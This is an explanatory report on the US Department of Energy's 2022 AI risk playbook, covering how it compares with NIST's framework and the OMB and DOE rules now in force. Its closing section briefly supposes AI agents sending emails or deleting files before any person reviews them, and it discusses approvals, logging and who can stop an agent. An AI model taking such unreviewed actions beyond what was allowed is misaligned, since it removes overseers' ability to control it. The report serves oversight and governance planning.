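| Reject | Refuse to run the risk, and stop using the new model in summer |
| Transfer | Pay an outside forecaster that covers the cost of large errors |
| Mitigate | Add the temperature warning, retrain the model and test it on past heat waves |

The team chooses to mitigate the risk. Transferring it would have covered only the financial loss, since the operator would still be responsible for keeping the power on. The playbook has no table linking tier and severity to a response, so the team has a "prescribed action" to follow only if its organisation has already set one.

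A useful log item includes the person responsible, the evidence for the decision and the test the new version must pass before the team closes the item. An item with only the words "heat wave, resolved" would be of little use the following summer. The entry also recommends applying the lessons to maintenance. The UK Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* goes further and encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with a team in central government. A shared log would let another grid operator learn from this heat wave.

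### Who should set the numbers?

Letting the team set its own thresholds makes sense because systems that look alike can fail in opposite conditions. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) found that the hottest days were the easiest to forecast. The error score fell from about 0.84 on days averaging below 15°C to about 0.48 on days above 35°C, probably because households there switch heaters on and off unpredictably in winter. A national rule built around heat waves would have directed the city's attention to summer rather than winter, when its forecasts were worse.

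A formula wouldn't remove the need for judgement either. When Hong and Lee used market prices to estimate the relative cost of shortages and surpluses, the prices sometimes implied that operators should aim below the middle forecast. They concluded that prices leave out part of the cost of unreliable supply, and added a premium that each operator has to choose.

The argument for fixed tiers and thresholds is that they make teams accountable. AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at the University of Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It was writing about advanced AI, but the point also applies to a demand forecast. A team that chooses its own formula can choose a lenient one, and tier 4 may mean quite different things to different teams.

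The playbook is right not to impose one error limit on every project. It also lacks a scoring method, which is harder to defend because an organisation can't compare its models without one. DOE could have supplied a worked example and let teams depart from it if they gave a written reason. Until an organisation has its own method, a reviewer has to judge the team's reasoning as well as its numbers.

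### What a reviewer should ask to see

1. The list of entries the team considered, with a reason for each one it set aside.
2. The metric to beat, dated before testing, and the old model's score on the same data.
3. The risk tier, the calculation behind it and the name of whoever approved it.
4. The provenance document, including when each input became available and how many heat wave days the data contain.
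5. The validation report, with the dates of the training and test periods and separate results for extreme weather.
6. The integration test results, the current inventory of third-party code, the model's permissions and the data licences.
7. The monitoring plan, with its limits, the person who can override them and the fallback model's results in past heat waves.
8. The issue log, including the risks the team decided to accept.

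## How the playbook compares with NIST's framework and with DOE's rules today

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) describes results that an organisation should achieve, whereas DOE's playbook lists things that can go wrong. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. An unofficial guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 72 of these results, grouped under four functions:

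- *Govern* sets up the policies, roles and habits that the rest of the work depends on.
- *Map* establishes what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, so that the organisation can decide whether to go ahead.
- *Measure* tests the system for the risks found under Map and keeps track of them.
- *Manage* decides how to respond to those risks and carries out the response.

According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), Govern runs through the other three functions, and most organisations would start with Map once their governance is in place. An organisation can choose the outcomes that suit it, as they are not a checklist.

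Many entries in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory table have a counterpart in the framework:

| Function | Result in NIST's framework | Playbook entry and its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | An inventory of AI systems | "Misunderstood Risk Rating Requirements": record each model's code, data inputs and retraining frequency |
| Govern | Policies on risks from third parties | "Data Vendor Risks": make vendors supply provenance information under their service agreements |
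| Map | A record of what the system can't do | "Unknown System Limitations and Boundary Conditions": test the limits while framing the project |
| Measure | Assessment by people who did not build the system | "Missing Model Replication": have an independent team reproduce the results from the documentation |
| Measure | A model that people can explain | "Black Box AI": use an interpretable model whenever possible |
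| Manage | A response to each risk | "Issue Log and Resolution Risks": accept, reject, transfer or mitigate |

DOE does not define its four responses to risk. NIST gives nearly the same list, with "avoiding" where DOE has "reject", so a team can reasonably read rejecting a risk as avoiding it.

### Is the playbook "closely aligned" with the framework?

In 2024, DOE described the playbook as "closely aligned" with NIST's framework. DOE had published the playbook five months before NIST released version 1.0 of the framework, so it knew the framework only through drafts and contacts with NIST staff. Any close match with the final text would have to come from that cooperation, from ideas the two agencies shared, or from a comparison DOE made later.

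The claim holds up fairly well on subject matter, as the table shows. It is weaker on structure, because DOE sorts its risks by lifecycle stage and by the principles of Executive Order 13960, while NIST sorts its results by function. The level of detail also differs, since the Oak Ridge table has at least five entries on the availability, representativeness and suitability of data, which NIST covers in a single result under Map. But NIST includes the environmental impact of training a model, which none of the Oak Ridge entries on framing, data or modelling covers.

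In its post on the playbook, Stanford Law School compared DOE's nine principles with a list of lifecycle principles from an earlier post on NIST's framework, and found that some matched directly, some partly and some not at all. This is only indirect evidence about alignment, because the school compared principles and did not go through the framework's 72 results.

"Closely aligned" is fair if it means that the two documents deal with many of the same problems and rarely conflict. It would mislead a team that took it to mean that working through the playbook amounts to following the framework. A team that has to show it has done both needs its own table matching playbook entries to NIST outcomes. The most useful part of that table will be the outcomes without a matching entry.

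The team should also date the table, because NIST is revising the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the results on workforce diversity, which correspond to DOE's "Lack of Diversified Development Team", may change or disappear. Version 1.0 was still current in May 2026, according to the unofficial guide.

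### NIST has a playbook too

NIST published the first complete version of its AI RMF Playbook, a companion to the framework, on 30 March 2023. The playbook explains each of the framework's outcomes and suggests actions to take and questions to document, but it does not list risks. Under Govern, for instance, it suggests testing incident response plans and setting up whistleblower policies.

The two playbooks therefore suit different needs. An engineer who suspects that the training data are unrepresentative can find advice on sampling in DOE's catalogue. A manager who has to show that the organisation can handle an incident will find NIST's suggestions more useful. Many of DOE's entries build on model risk management, and NIST suggests doing the same, among other strategies, where no regulation or professional standard tells an organisation how to respond to risks.

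### What happened to DOE's playbook

As of September 2024, DOE planned to update the 2022 playbook, but its main AI documents since then contain no sign that it did. DOE's October 2025 compliance plan doesn't mention the playbook, even in the section on agency policies, where it would fit. There, DOE instead commits to incorporating principles from the NIST AI RMF Playbook and from AI 600-1, NIST's supplement on generative AI.

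DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the same month, names only one reference in its governance chapter, the department's Generative AI Reference Guide. The strategy also sets goals to standardise how DOE evaluates AI systems and to produce "comprehensive best practices and implementation guidance". If DOE regarded the 2022 playbook as its standard method, the chapter would probably have mentioned it.

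None of this means that DOE has withdrawn the playbook. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, gives DOE a reason to keep it. The memorandum encourages agencies to continue with their existing AI guidelines where these don't conflict with OMB's requirements. It still requires AI use to be trustworthy in accordance with Executive Order 13960, so the principles behind the catalogue remain in force. The playbook is best treated as old guidance that DOE has stopped citing in its main AI documents. A team that relies on an entry should save a dated copy in case DOE changes or removes it.

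The playbook's lack of an obvious owner may help explain the silence. AITO, which wrote it, does not appear in the strategy's list of offices working on AI. By October 2025, the Chief AI Officer, the Office of the Chief Information Officer, and the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies led AI governance together, and an AI Governance Board under the Deputy Secretary coordinated the work. DOE explained that it had preferred a board to "a dedicated, singular office", which AITO had been.

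The arrangement soon changed again. DOE's generative AI policy, approved that December, names the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps and the Chief Information Officer's staff as support for the Chief AI Officer. It does not mention the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. These documents show who took over AITO's coordinating role but don't make anyone responsible for the playbook.

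### What binds a DOE team now

The main rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025. Its minimum practices apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, access to government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and sensitive or classified information.

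OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact. Those relevant to DOE include safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, industrial equipment that could seriously injure people, work with hazardous chemicals, and control of access to government facilities. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer.

A system can be high-impact even if a person checks its output. If DOE itself ran a demand-forecasting model like the one in the worked example, DOE would have to determine how much the schedule depended on the forecast and whether a bad forecast could endanger the power supply, even though engineers reviewed each one. A team could also rate a model tier 2 under the playbook and still have to treat it as high-impact.

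DOE's High-Impact AI Working Group wrote a checklist for making the decision, and the Chief Information Officer's staff planned to request it when they review AI purchases. The process still depends heavily on offices reporting their own systems, so a team that never fills in the checklist could go unnoticed until the annual inventory.

From April 2026 an agency must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't follow the minimum practices, with these exceptions:

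- *Pilots* are exempt if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in or out, and the practices still apply where practicable.
- *Waivers* come only from the Chief AI Officer, who must find in writing that a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertifies it every year, and the agency publishes a summary.
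- *Research* is exempt unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for an agency.
- *National security systems* come under other policies.

Vought's memorandum is less clear about the national laboratories. It uses a statutory definition of "agency" that excludes government facilities run by contractors, including laboratories engaged in national defence research and production. But it also covers AI developed or used on an agency's behalf, so a laboratory team building a tool for a DOE office may not be exempt.

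### How far the playbook helps with the seven minimum practices

1. *Testing before deployment.* This is where the playbook helps most. "Lack of Model Performance Assessment" and "Lack of Sensitivity and Scenario Analysis" cover much of what a test plan needs. They are less useful for a bought system, because the validator's checklist assumes access to the data and the model's inputs. In that case OMB requires another method, such as sending the system queries and studying the answers, or giving the vendor test data to run.

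2. *An AI impact assessment.* The entries supply material for several parts of it. "Missing Business Drivers" helps with benefits and costs, and the provenance document covers much of the section on data. The playbook has no template for the assessment as a whole, though. The team still has to set a schedule for reassessment, find a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development, and get a signature from the person accepting the risk.

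3. *Ongoing monitoring.* "Model Instability" and the fallback entry cover drift and the response to it. OMB also wants monitoring to pick up harm to privacy and civil rights. "Not Fully Understood Intended Model Use and Impact" comes close by recommending continuous assessment of the decisions tied to a model's output, but the team has to work out what to look for.

4. *Training for operators.* "Missing Compliance Governance" recommends helping users understand how the model works, and the Oak Ridge table has ten workforce entries to draw on. OMB requires periodic training specific to the system, which a general catalogue cannot provide.

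5. *Human oversight and a fail-safe.* The fallback model is a good example of a fail-safe. The automated approval of updates in "Scalability Risks" conflicts with this practice, because nobody would be accountable for putting the new version into service.

6. *Human review and appeals.* Help is thin here. The entry on feature importance mentions a channel through which people can seek an explanation, but an explanation does not change a wrong decision. OMB requires access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

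7. *Feedback from users and the public.* Several entries recommend including representatives of the people a model will affect. That may improve the design, but a few representatives on a review team don't give everyone else a way to comment. Vought suggests usability tests, public hearings and requests for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The memorandum also helps with the playbook's contradiction over whether routine retraining counts as a change to the model. OMB requires reassessment after a "significant modification", which it defines as an update that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Under that test, a team that retrains its model every week can treat the retraining as routine as long as last month's validation report still describes the model accurately.

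### DOE's policy on generative AI

DOE has additional rules for generative AI, which produces content such as text, code and images. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called Policy 203.1, took effect for high-impact uses on 2 April 2026. High-impact systems already running on that date had to comply or stop. The policy would not apply to a model that only forecasts demand, but M-25-21 still could.

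The Chief AI Officer must approve every high-impact use of generative AI before deployment. An approved tool needs new approval for each new high-impact use, so a team with a chatbot approved for drafting emails can't use it to help decide who gets into a secure site without asking again. This is stricter than M-25-21, which lets officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risk. The Chief AI Officer can waive specific OMB requirements, but must report each waiver to OMB, review it regularly and post a redacted summary. Pilots that involve no sensitive data or critical operations can use a faster certification process.

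Contractors using generative AI remain subject to existing federal and DOE rules. Other requirements apply to staff covered by the policy, even when the use is not high-impact. These requirements include security approval for each product and labels on any direct AI output with a legal or binding effect.

DOE changed the policy's research exemption within a month. The version of 29 December 2025 exempted basic and applied research except where the aim was to develop particular applications for the department or the nation, and gave the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme of AI for science, as an example. The version of 28 January 2026, which DOE labelled an administrative change, drops that exception, so all basic and applied research is now outside the policy.

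M-25-21 has its own, narrower exemption, so a research team building a generative AI tool for DOE to use could be exempt from Policy 203.1 but still have to follow OMB's minimum practices if the tool is high-impact. A team that reads only DOE's policy could miss that requirement.

Policy 203.1 was still in use in May 2026, when DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) linked to it. The letter explains to procurement staff how to apply a newer OMB memorandum on unbiased AI, M-26-04, so a team buying AI needs to check the letter as well.

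### What a catalogue from 2022 misses

DOE released the playbook before most of its staff had any reason to use a chatbot at work. The Oak Ridge entries on data mention generative models as a way to make synthetic records, but don't cover employees asking a system to write a report or summarise a contract.

The playbook's clearest gap concerns invented facts. Its advice on accuracy works best when each output can be checked against a correct answer, as a forecast can once the day is over. A summary of a safety report has many acceptable versions, but one invented sentence can make an otherwise accurate summary dangerous, and an average error rate would not show the reader which sentence was invented.

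AI 600-1, which NIST published in July 2024, treats this as a separate risk called confabulation. The unofficial guide lists it as one of the supplement's 12 risks, which also include data privacy, information security and intellectual property. AI 600-1 resembles DOE's catalogue more than the NIST AI RMF Playbook does because it attaches actions to named risks. That makes it the more natural addition for a team already using DOE's entries.

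DOE makes users responsible for the accuracy of any generated output they rely on. They have to check its facts, its logic and whether it fits the context, and check more when the stakes are higher. That is sensible, but it depends on people staying careful with text that usually looks right. The policy includes no method for measuring how often a tool's output contains fabricated information, so a team should test this itself on documents whose contents it already knows.

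The older entries also don't address sensitive data in prompts. "Data Privacy Risks" covers the data used to build a model and the private information a model might produce, but an employee can also disclose a confidential document by pasting it into a chatbot's prompt. DOE's later *Department of Energy Generative Artificial Intelligence Reference Guide*, whose second version drew on more than 30 offices, sites and laboratories, advises users not to enter nonpublic data unless they have the necessary permissions or the tool is approved for that use, FedScoop reported. It also suggests a privacy impact assessment before deployment.

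Policy 203.1 makes much of this advice mandatory. Users may not enter proprietary, personal or controlled government information into a tool approved only for open data. The rule applies to prompts in combination as well as individually. For example, an employee might ask separately about a substation's location, equipment and maintenance dates. Each question could be harmless alone, but an outsider could learn from all three when and where the site is vulnerable.

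The guide needs updating because its second version reflects a March 2024 OMB memorandum that M-25-21 has replaced. In October 2025, the Department of Energy was planning a third version. Where the guide and Policy 203.1 differ, a team should follow the policy.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, are still poorly covered. Policy 203.1 does not mention them, and its checks depend on someone reading an output before relying on it, but an agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone does. AI 600-1 does not list agents separately among its 12 risks, although one of those risks, "human-AI configuration" (how people and systems work together), is relevant. NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in 2026.

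Some of the playbook's advice still helps with agents. Restricting a system's access, as "Too Many Permissions" recommends, limits the damage an agent can do. The circuit breakers in the fallback entry are less suitable because they respond to falling performance. An agent that performs very well on average can still do serious harm with one action. M-25-21 covers fully autonomous systems, but it requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. For agents in other uses, a team has to decide which actions need a person's approval, what the system must log and who can stop it.
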